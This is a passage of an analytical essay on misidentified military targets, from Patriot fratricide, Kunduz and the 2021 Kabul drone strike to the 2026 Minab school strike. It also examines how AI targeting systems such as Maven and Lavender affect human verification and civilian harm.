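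The operators were supposed to catch such mistakes, but they had little to check the software against. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links to other radars were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found some of the skills operators needed to track aircraft had atrophied after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

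The operators therefore probably deferred to the software's classification, though the evidence does not prove how much this contributed. The Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It also counted a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it to be an enemy missile site.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. More control would probably not have been enough by itself, because an operator with a veto but no other source of information could only have guessed when to use it.

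### The Kunduz hospital, October 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles its target and fires from the side, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Doctors Without Borders (2016), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counts 42 people killed, including 14 of its staff. According to CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, the crew was supporting American special forces and Afghan troops. The intended target was an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away.

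General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, explained the error to reporters that November. The aircraft had moved away from the city to avoid a possible missile, and its sensors were no longer accurate at that distance, so the coordinates the crew received led it to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched a description from the Afghan troops, and chose the hospital. When the gunship came closer, the same coordinates correctly led to the insurgents' building, but the crew continued to rely on the description.

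At Kunduz, the two parts of positive identification, function and location, pointed to different buildings. The crew could have stopped because of this disagreement, but instead relied on the description, which was easier to match to the wrong place. A short description of a large compound can fit several compounds, while a location discrepancy of hundreds of metres should be hard to dismiss.

The ground commander also believed that the gunship was attacking the right building, but he and the crew had different buildings in mind, so his agreement did little to confirm the target. Shortly before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters. The hospital was on a no-strike list there, but nobody matched the coordinates to the list in time.

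Connecticut Public's *Attack On MSF Hospital A 'Tragic But Avoidable Accident,' Pentagon Finds* (2015) reports that malfunctioning computers and communication failures made the human errors worse. CENTCOM also cited fatigue and the pace of operations. It found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, though none of them knew they were attacking a hospital. People can break the law without knowing this because the duty to verify covers the effort they make to check a target as well as what they believe about it.

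The military now loads the no-strike list into aircraft systems before take-off, so crews depend less on messages in flight. This is a good remedy for this failure because it shows the contrary evidence to the people about to fire. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) also recommends written procedures on how to use the list, which intelligence system to use and which headquarters is responsible for entering the information.

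### Eight hours over Kabul, August 2021

More time does not always improve identification. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The people who ordered the strike believed he was about to attack the airport for the Islamic State. A bomber had killed scores of people there three days earlier.

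The Intercept (2021) reports that Ahmadi had been under aerial surveillance for eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that the reviewers interviewed 29 people and found no criminal negligence.

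Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an example from Said's briefing. Ahmadi, driving a white Toyota Corolla, stopped at a place that analysts associated with the Islamic State. They saw somebody hand over a computer bag, which looked suspicious because the airport bomber had used one.

Under the odds rule, the bag was weak evidence. Suppose a bomber is twice as likely as an aid worker to hand over a computer bag. Seeing the handover should then double the odds that the driver is a bomber, perhaps from 1:100 to 1:50. If aid workers are just as likely to hand one over, since they also use computers, the odds should not change. Eight hours of video contains many such ambiguous actions. Analysts who expect a bomber can count each one as support and grow more certain as they watch, even if they learn nothing new.

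Continuous tracking, which is supposed to preserve a positive identification, preserved a mistaken one in Kabul because the analysts had misjudged the driver of the car they followed all day. Said thought that the intelligence itself was probably sound and that the staff had failed to correlate it correctly with what they were watching.

Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said's review found the video also showed signs of a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. This should have prompted the staff to reconsider the harm they expected to cause, although it did not prove that Ahmadi was harmless.

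Said asked reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, because the staff had been working quickly and under a serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his account raises questions about the methods behind the whole programme. The objection is a good one because, although the deadline was unusual, drone surveillance normally involves judging strangers' intentions from their movements on video.

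### Why several people's agreement did not help

The six cases fail in different places, and automation does not sort them neatly:

| Case | Who accepted the target | Main failure in verification | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | The captain, his air-defence adviser and the task force commander | Individuation, then judging reliability | Altitude on the adviser's console; the opinion of a nearby ship |
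| Black Hawks | The lead pilot, with apparent support from his wingman | Gathering information and judging its reliability | The AWACS crew's knowledge of the flight |
| Sayd Alim Kalay | The controller and the bomber's crew | Individuation | The team's own position |
| Patriot | The batteries' operators | Judging the reliability of the software's label | Not established; links to other radars were weak |
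| Kunduz | The aircrew and the ground commander | Individuation | The original coordinates; the no-strike list |
| Kabul | The staff controlling the strike | Judging reliability | Signs of a child on the video |

At Kunduz and on the Vincennes, people would have done better to trust their equipment, while the Patriot operators trusted theirs when they should have doubted it. The F-15 pilots relied on visual identification when the electronic check failed, and the Kabul analysts were interpreting ordinary video. Six well-known disasters cannot show whether automation makes misidentification more or less common overall, but they do show that relying on a person's judgement is not always safer than relying on a machine.

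In most of the cases, a person or device had information before the attack that contradicted the identification, but the people deciding did not have it, did not look at it or explained it away. Adding another person who heard the same reports would have done little. On the Vincennes, a second look at one console would have helped more than the agreement of everyone who had heard that the aircraft was descending.

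The fact that more than one person had usually agreed in these cases doesn't show that second checks fail, because investigators would find the same thing even if the checks worked very well. Suppose that three independent reviewers each wrongly accept 20% of false nominations, and any of them can stop an attack. Of 1,000 false nominations, they would stop 992 and let eight through. An investigator who studied only those eight attacks would find that all three reviewers had approved every one.

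The agreement therefore results partly from how the cases were selected. How people came to agree is better evidence, because it shows whether they had separate information.

### Hindsight and attacks that somebody stopped

Investigators also know the outcome of the strike, and a sign of a child is much easier to see on a recording when the viewer knows that children died. Said told reporters that he had spent weeks reviewing data that the staff in Kabul had to absorb within hours.

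Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to find mistakes. An official familiar with the Black Hawk investigation told GAO that more than 130 mistakes were involved. Yet the same operation had flown for over 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. Some of the mistakes had probably also happened on many of those days. To find out which ones mattered most, investigators would need to compare the shootdown with intercepts that ended well.

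Official inquiries have other weaknesses. The Black Hawk board wrongly blamed the helicopters' identification code for the lack of an electronic reply. It also repeated a former commander's inaccurate statement that the officer on the AWACS had no power to stop the attack. The Pentagon later refused to let GAO interview key officials from the disciplinary proceedings. After Kunduz, Campbell rejected several of the investigators' general findings because they were unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. The full report on Kabul remains classified. These reports are still the best evidence available on who knew what, but they are less reliable on how much each failure contributed.

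The most serious objection to relying on these investigations is that they cover only failures. If reviewers stop a mistaken attack, there is usually nothing to investigate, so the six cases cannot show how many mistaken attacks confirmation has stopped.

Some records describe attacks that people called off. About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, F-15 pilots in the same operation were preparing to attack an Iraqi fighter that they thought was inside the no-fly zone. The officer on the AWACS had determined that it was outside the zone and also suspected a trap, and he told the pilots to stop. They did not respond to several calls, so he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base, and they went back to their patrol point.

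This shows that a second check can work when the checker has separate information and the authority to insist. The check nearly failed, because the pilots at first ignored the officer. The director of flight operations then reminded the fighter squadrons that the officer's word was final. A week later, the pilots who found the Black Hawks did not consult the officer on the AWACS, who waited too long to intervene.

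In another example, from Iraq, a command-post team confirmed the wrong mosque, and somebody called off the bomb during the F-16's final run. A more modest example involves the cruiser Vincennes. Minutes before it fired on the airliner, it challenged an Iranian military patrol aircraft and let it go after the aircraft's crew replied that they were on a search mission and would keep away. The same kind of warning failed with the airliner, whose pilot was probably too busy during the climb to listen to the emergency frequency.

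These examples show that people do prevent some wrong attacks, but they are too few and too haphazard to give a rate. After Kunduz, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan recommended reviewing every strike on a building, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Such reviews would make it possible to compare good strikes with bad ones. To measure what confirmation prevents, a force would also have to record each attack that somebody stopped, why they stopped it and what the target turned out to be. The last is the hardest to establish, because if a building is not bombed, nobody may ever go there to find out who was inside.

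## The Minab school strike of February 2026

All six of those misidentifications happened before decision-support software became central to American targeting. By 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, American staffs were using the Maven Smart System to prepare much of their target list. That morning, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

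*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of how the strike happened. The reporters spoke to officials who were involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation and asked not to be named. Anyone can check the satellite images of the school, but most of what is known about the military's decisions depends on anonymous officials like these.

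### The death toll and who fired

Most of the published death tolls come from Iranian officials or state media. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), Minab's general prosecutor counted 156 dead in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician at a nearby clinic and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

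Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) cites Iran's Press TV for a toll of 168 dead, 123 of them children. A CNN report on the website of the television station KEYT attributes a count of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media. Somebody probably mistook a total of 168 people for a total of 168 children. American lawmakers used a reported figure of 175 in an October letter that Rep. Crow's office (2026) published.

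Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes the journalist Banafsheh Zand, who said in March that only regime sources had confirmed the numbers and asked why boys would have been in a girls' school. Many news reports call it a girls' school, but the prosecutor's count includes 73 boys and 47 girls. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes the conflict research group's separate effort to record the names and ages of the dead. AP (2026), which drew on that work, reports that the strike killed over 100 children, though the exact total remains uncertain.

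The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. It is the only party to the war that has Tomahawks. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) also reports, citing an unnamed American official, that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault.

### A school listed as a naval facility

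Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy in one compound. Straight Arrow News reports that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, while Bloomberg reports that the walls and entrances were completed in about 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. These images were commercially available, and the school operated openly.

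Officials told Bloomberg that at least one American analyst noticed the changes to the building as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The building kept its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility in the records that staff used for targeting. American intelligence therefore had evidence for at least six years that this classification was out of date, but somebody reading only the target record would not have seen it.

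The targeting databases also contained warnings that some Iranian target records were outdated and needed review, according to a Straight Arrow News summary of a July CNN report. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the school strike. That implies that the school's own record was marked, though the sources may have meant the general decision to proceed with old records.

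A warning that a record is old is a good reason to look at a recent picture, even though an old record can still be right. For a fixed building, this takes minutes. The officials told Bloomberg that planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, so they had a reason not to delay. That could justify attacking a working naval headquarters on the first day, but it does not explain why nobody had corrected the record in the years before.

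In Sari's four-part division, individuation seems to have succeeded. United Nations investigators concluded that the school building was the intended target, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or the attack on the base next door. The missiles hit the building in the file, but the file misidentified it. This is the same kind of error as attacking a headquarters that the enemy has left, and rechecking the coordinates would not have prevented it.

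A strike near Kuhestak on 1 September seems to have gone wrong for a different reason. In their letter, the lawmakers cite a Washington Post report that six American weapons were aimed at a communications complex and one missed. They say that five civilians died at a wedding nearby. Better verification of the complex would not have prevented the miss, but a check for civilians nearby might have led the staff to delay the strike.

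Reports differ on what the staff believed they were attacking in Minab. Bloomberg describes a building still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Reuters' summary of the UN report, published in The Straits Times as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the Americans relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different checks. A recent image could have shown that the building was a school, while confirming the commander's presence would have required fresh evidence about one person's movements.

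### What staff expected from Maven

The site passed through a multi-stage review that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Officials told Bloomberg that the building was entered into Maven with its classification uncorrected and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. They said preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said this demand left less time to finalize targets.

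Some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence, according to the same officials. It is not clear why they expected this, and a lack of warnings is reassuring only if the software checks for such problems. If the account is right, this is an example of missing a problem because a machine did not flag it, the half of automation bias that the aircraft and drone experiments did not test.

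This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If commanders saw the warnings and approved the target anyway, better software would have helped little. If the warnings were in the databases but did not appear on the screens staff used, a software change might have prevented the strike. The unreleased investigation may show which happened.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract terms. The staff may therefore have misunderstood what Maven checked, even if Palantir is right about its obligations. Someone should have established before the war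 what the software checked.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or give a rate of false alarms. The change is sensible, but the functions can use only the information Maven has access to, so they would still miss a note like the analyst's if it were in a system that nobody had connected to Maven. Staff will also have more reason to expect a warning when a target is wrong, and may look less carefully when none appears.

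Nothing published so far shows that AI misclassified the building, although the phrase "overreliance on AI" in many reports about the strike can easily give that impression. The reported failure is that people and software relied on the same old record, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Maven may have made the error more dangerous by quickly turning that record into a recommendation, but this claim comes from anonymous officials, who may find it easier to blame a program than their colleagues. Palantir has an incentive to blame the people instead of the program.

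### The civilian-harm staff

Officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Biden administration had built up its staff of such specialists after the 2021 Kabul drone strike. Their work includes mapping a target's civilian surroundings, assessing whether civilians are present and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine.

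Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the programme. Straight Arrow News cites a ProPublica report that about 200 people had once worked on it and that the administration eliminated around 90% of the mission. Bloomberg also reports a cut of roughly 90% across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few positions to help with the Iran campaign. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress requires the Pentagon to maintain, went from more than 30 people to seven. These figures come largely from former personnel and unnamed officials, but they agree closely.

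If each review took half an hour, Centcom's original team of ten could have reviewed 1,000 targets in a little over a working week. One person would need about three months, so in practice that person could review only a small part of the list.

The officials Bloomberg cited were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the school. A review would have had a better chance than rereading the target record, because someone mapping the surroundings might have used a recent image or a local map. But the officials blamed a decision to leave the team out of planning as well as the staff cuts, and even a full team would have made no difference if nobody had shown it the list.

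Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress earlier in 2026 that the command was working to improve how it limits civilian harm. The command held a symposium on the subject in October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### The UN mission's legal conclusion

On 17 September, a fact-finding mission of three independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported on the strike. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the experts considered the school clearly identifiable and found no information that anyone used it for military purposes.

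The conclusion depends heavily on the duty to verify. The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the building was a military objective, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". In its view, US forces attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and were reckless about whether they would hit one.

The distinction between negligence and recklessness matters because a careless mistake can breach the duty to verify without being a war crime. Even recklessness may not be enough in every court: the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. CNN's report about the warnings could be important in any legal case, because a commander who saw that the school's record was out of date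 and approved the strike anyway would be much easier to call reckless than one who never saw the warning.

The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that it had no access to Iran and had interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, which also covers the country's violent repression of protesters. The mission attributed the strike to the United States based partly on the type of missile and on media reports about the preliminary American inquiry, so its report and the press accounts are not fully independent evidence of who carried out the strike. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

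Zand told Fox News that the school was for the children of Guard navy personnel and that its location showed how Iran uses civilians as shields. Iran has a duty to keep civilians away from military sites where feasible, and Amnesty International has urged it to do so. But the children of naval personnel are civilians, and being next to a base does not make a school a military objective.

The American government rejected the report. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Officials have repeated that the United States does not target civilians, and President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on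 purpose. Neither statement addresses the mission's charge of recklessness, which does not require anyone to have known that the building was a school.

Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, Sputnik reported in November.

### The unreleased investigation

In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would investigate, and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." CNN's sources said the investigator submitted findings to Centcom in April. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official later told CNN that the investigation was delayed because the military needed to examine mistakes going back years.

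That may be a good reason for a longer inquiry, but commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used what the investigators learned from interviews to look for similar errors on their own target lists. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarizes CNN's report that Centcom had "locked down" this information and let only a few officers see it. By early July, military leaders had also not ordered the fuller intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an intelligence assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted Trump's claims about their success.

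In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike.

Both houses of Congress have drafted measures to force disclosure. The Senate's defence bill would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon submits its unredacted investigations of civilian harm, AP (2026) reported in June. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon still described it as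 ongoing.

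## Software-nominated targets in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

The school in Minab was one of thousands of targets that American forces struck in Iran while using the Maven Smart System, and the public knows much less about the other targets. Most public knowledge of targeting software in war comes from army trials, a count of strikes in Somalia, anonymous Israeli officers, and the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026.

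### How Maven turns sensor data into a nomination

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Manson says in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) that they sometimes got through as little as 4% of it. The first algorithms marked people, vehicles and other objects on the screen. Palantir later became the main builder of the Maven Smart System, which combines such detections with other information on one map.

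A nomination starts with data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and sometimes mobile phones or social media. More than 179 data feeds now flow into the system, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Computer-vision models search the images for military equipment and for changes, such as vehicles gathering at a previously empty site. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of earlier Bloomberg reporting, describes a map that outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue.

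An analyst reviews the images the software has highlighted. If the analyst proposes an object as a target, the software passes it to the people who can approve a strike, then to a firing unit, and afterwards to analysts who assess the damage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this as a faster way through the Army's existing approval process. In a demonstration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

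The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did much of the testing, used to have people at six steps in the process: choosing an approach, assessing the data, deciding to act, passing on the decision, firing, and reporting the result. Manson told The Verge that with Maven, people only made the decision and fired, and supervised the machine while it collected data. People therefore still confirm targets, but those removed from the other steps could catch errors as well as make them. For example, a clerk copying out a target's details might mistype a digit but might also recognize the name of a clinic.

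By 2026 the system also used large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Lyngaas cites sources who say that such tools sifted data and flagged potential targets in Iran, but Manson says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the language models speed up the process and do not do the computer vision that finds targets. Even in that smaller role, a model that summarizes a target's file would affect what the reviewer reads.

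Manson also reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, produces some intelligence reports without human involvement. A reviewer could mistake such a report for independent support for a nomination when both came from the same image. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the agency puts a standard notice on its AI-generated products, which should make this mistake easier to avoid.

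### The 18th Airborne Corps trials

One summer evening in 2020, soldiers at Fort Liberty in North Carolina were studying satellite images scanned by an AI program, which proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, which destroyed the tank. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg feature, calls this the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program located and identified.

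The trial showed that the links between the satellite, the software, the soldiers and the launcher worked. It was an easy test of confirmation because the tank stood on a training ground, so nobody had to ask whether it was a lawful target or who lived nearby.

The work grew into a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find, check and rank targets, first in simulations and then with live ammunition. Software companies revised their programs in 90-day cycles, with engineers working beside the soldiers. C4ISRNET reported that Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said passing a target digitally took less than a minute by August 2024. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that he still gave Maven only a "C".

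Probasco's study compares the corps' 20-person targeting cell with the 2,000 staff of 2003. It describes the Army's next goal as 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. At that rate, if all 20 people did nothing but review targets, they could spend 72 seconds on each. Airwars, citing the geospatial agency's former director, reports that the system can already handle 1,000 an hour.

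The published figures on how well Maven recognizes objects are old, and they measure different things:

| Setting | Maven | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia, from December 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Not given |
| First-generation models in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Less than 30% accurate, at times less than 10% | Not given |
| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, reported by 2024 | About 60% of objects identified correctly | 84% |

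The first figure comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, and the second also originates in the book. None of these figures describes the software that American staffs used in 2026, after years of new training data and better models. The 60% figure cannot be used in the odds rule because it does not separate launchers the program missed from lorries it wrongly flagged.

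Accuracy can also change within days. When the corps began using Maven to find Russian equipment in Ukraine in 2022, models trained mostly on images of deserts failed to recognize tanks in snow. The Americans collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had companies retrain the models, in some cases overnight. The corps then passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day, and the Ukrainians decided what to strike.

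Probasco found that soldiers in the trials switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. This is good evidence that people do not always defer to the machine. However, it is easier to notice that a program has started to fail in bad weather than to spot one false nomination in an otherwise correct list.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven's first algorithms went to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the project chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people.

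Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars that The Intercept also published, compares alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the counts, from which the last row is calculated:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
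| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the extra deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so only about 19 of the 79 deaths reflect greater harm per strike. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with a little over 30 of the 153 later ones. With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference in rates.

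Airwars draws heavily on local Somali news and social media, and its counts are probably much closer to the truth than the official ones. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Airwars put civilian deaths since 2007 at between 71 and 139, while US Africa Command admitted to two. But villagers may not know which country's aircraft dropped a bomb, and they almost certainly can't tell whether software helped choose the target.

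The timing cannot show that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which The Intercept (2019) links to looser targeting standards. Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules also applied for about nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison less clear.

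Operators did not always use Maven after it arrived. The software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it marked so many things that the operators found it distracting. Kraus reports that they disconnected it and resumed using it only after a contractor helped them adjust it. Some of the strikes in the "after" column may therefore not have involved Maven.

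Shabibi's headline is about rising harm, but he reports only that he found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but Maven could still have prevented some mistakes while the looser rules caused more. It could also have worked as intended, found more targets, and so led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without making any single strike less accurate.

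### Barisha and western Iraq

Once the operators in Somalia had Maven working, it detected a person hiding in bushes during a live raid. No human observer had seen the person, and the detection could have saved the soldiers' lives. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

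One of the men inside, a farm labourer named Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly recognized a vehicle, and the mistake was deciding that the people in it were a lawful target. A program that finds more objects gives people more of these decisions to make, and during a raid they may have only seconds for each.

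The United States came closer to acknowledging civilian harm from an AI-assisted strike after a night of attacks in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets for the roughly 85 strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the attacks had killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and obtained the Pentagon's condolence letter to his family.

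The military has admitted the death but not that AI was involved. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was to blame, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process," then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

Al-Rawi's family says he was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it. If the car was the intended target, the nomination may have been correct, and the failure may have been in checking who was nearby. A count of civilian deaths does not separate this kind of failure from a false nomination, and the two need different remedies.

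### Gospel, Lavender and the 20-second review

According to press reports, the Israeli military used a system called Gospel to propose targets in its war in Gaza, mainly buildings, and another called Lavender to propose people. Airwars says Gospel produced targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". At one stage, Lavender listed 37,000 people as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas.

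An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2024, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage." The officer said they did dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

The Israeli military disputes this. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes its statement that "information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The military has also denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts must examine each target independently. However, Chatham House notes that The New York Times has also reported that AI was used in identifying potential targets in Gaza. Neither the officer's account nor the military's statement includes a record of review times that would settle the matter.

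The two accounts are partly compatible, since an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name is still using the software as a tool. The officer also spoke of "this stage", so other people may have checked the same targets earlier or later. One officer's experience may not be typical either. Many participants in the experiments on Israeli personnel were reluctant to trust a machine's proposals, although they had no daily list to get through.

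Going by the officer's figures, lack of time seems not to have been the only problem, since even 90 reviews at 20 seconds each take only half an hour. The officer may have had other work, or may have thought that a longer look would make no difference. One person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

Checking a person is also harder than checking a vehicle. A reviewer may see at a glance that a supposed launcher is a lorry, but a photograph rarely shows whether somebody belongs to Hamas. The reviewer has to look at the evidence behind the nomination, such as whose phone it was and how old the information is, and 20 seconds is not enough for that.

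### Tempo and review in the 2026 war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to The Verge. By early April the total was about 12,000, Manson told Hendrix, which is an average of roughly 300 a day. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with capacity for more.

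A military can strike fixed sites quickly without rushing the checks, because staff can examine them months before a war begins, as they had the chance to do in Minab. Staff have much less time to check mobile launchers and other targets that appear during the fighting. Kurilla seems to have had these targets in mind when he used the word "dynamically".

An official told Manson that Maven had raised the United States' number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and to as many as 5,000 with language models. The Verge describes these as targets hit, and GZERO Media as targets the system could process. The second description is more plausible, because at 5,000 strikes a day American forces would have reached 12,000 in less than three days. Checking 5,000 nominations a day for half an hour each would take about 208 people working 12-hour shifts.

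Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them. Her book came out within weeks of the start of the war, so this almost certainly happened before the war.

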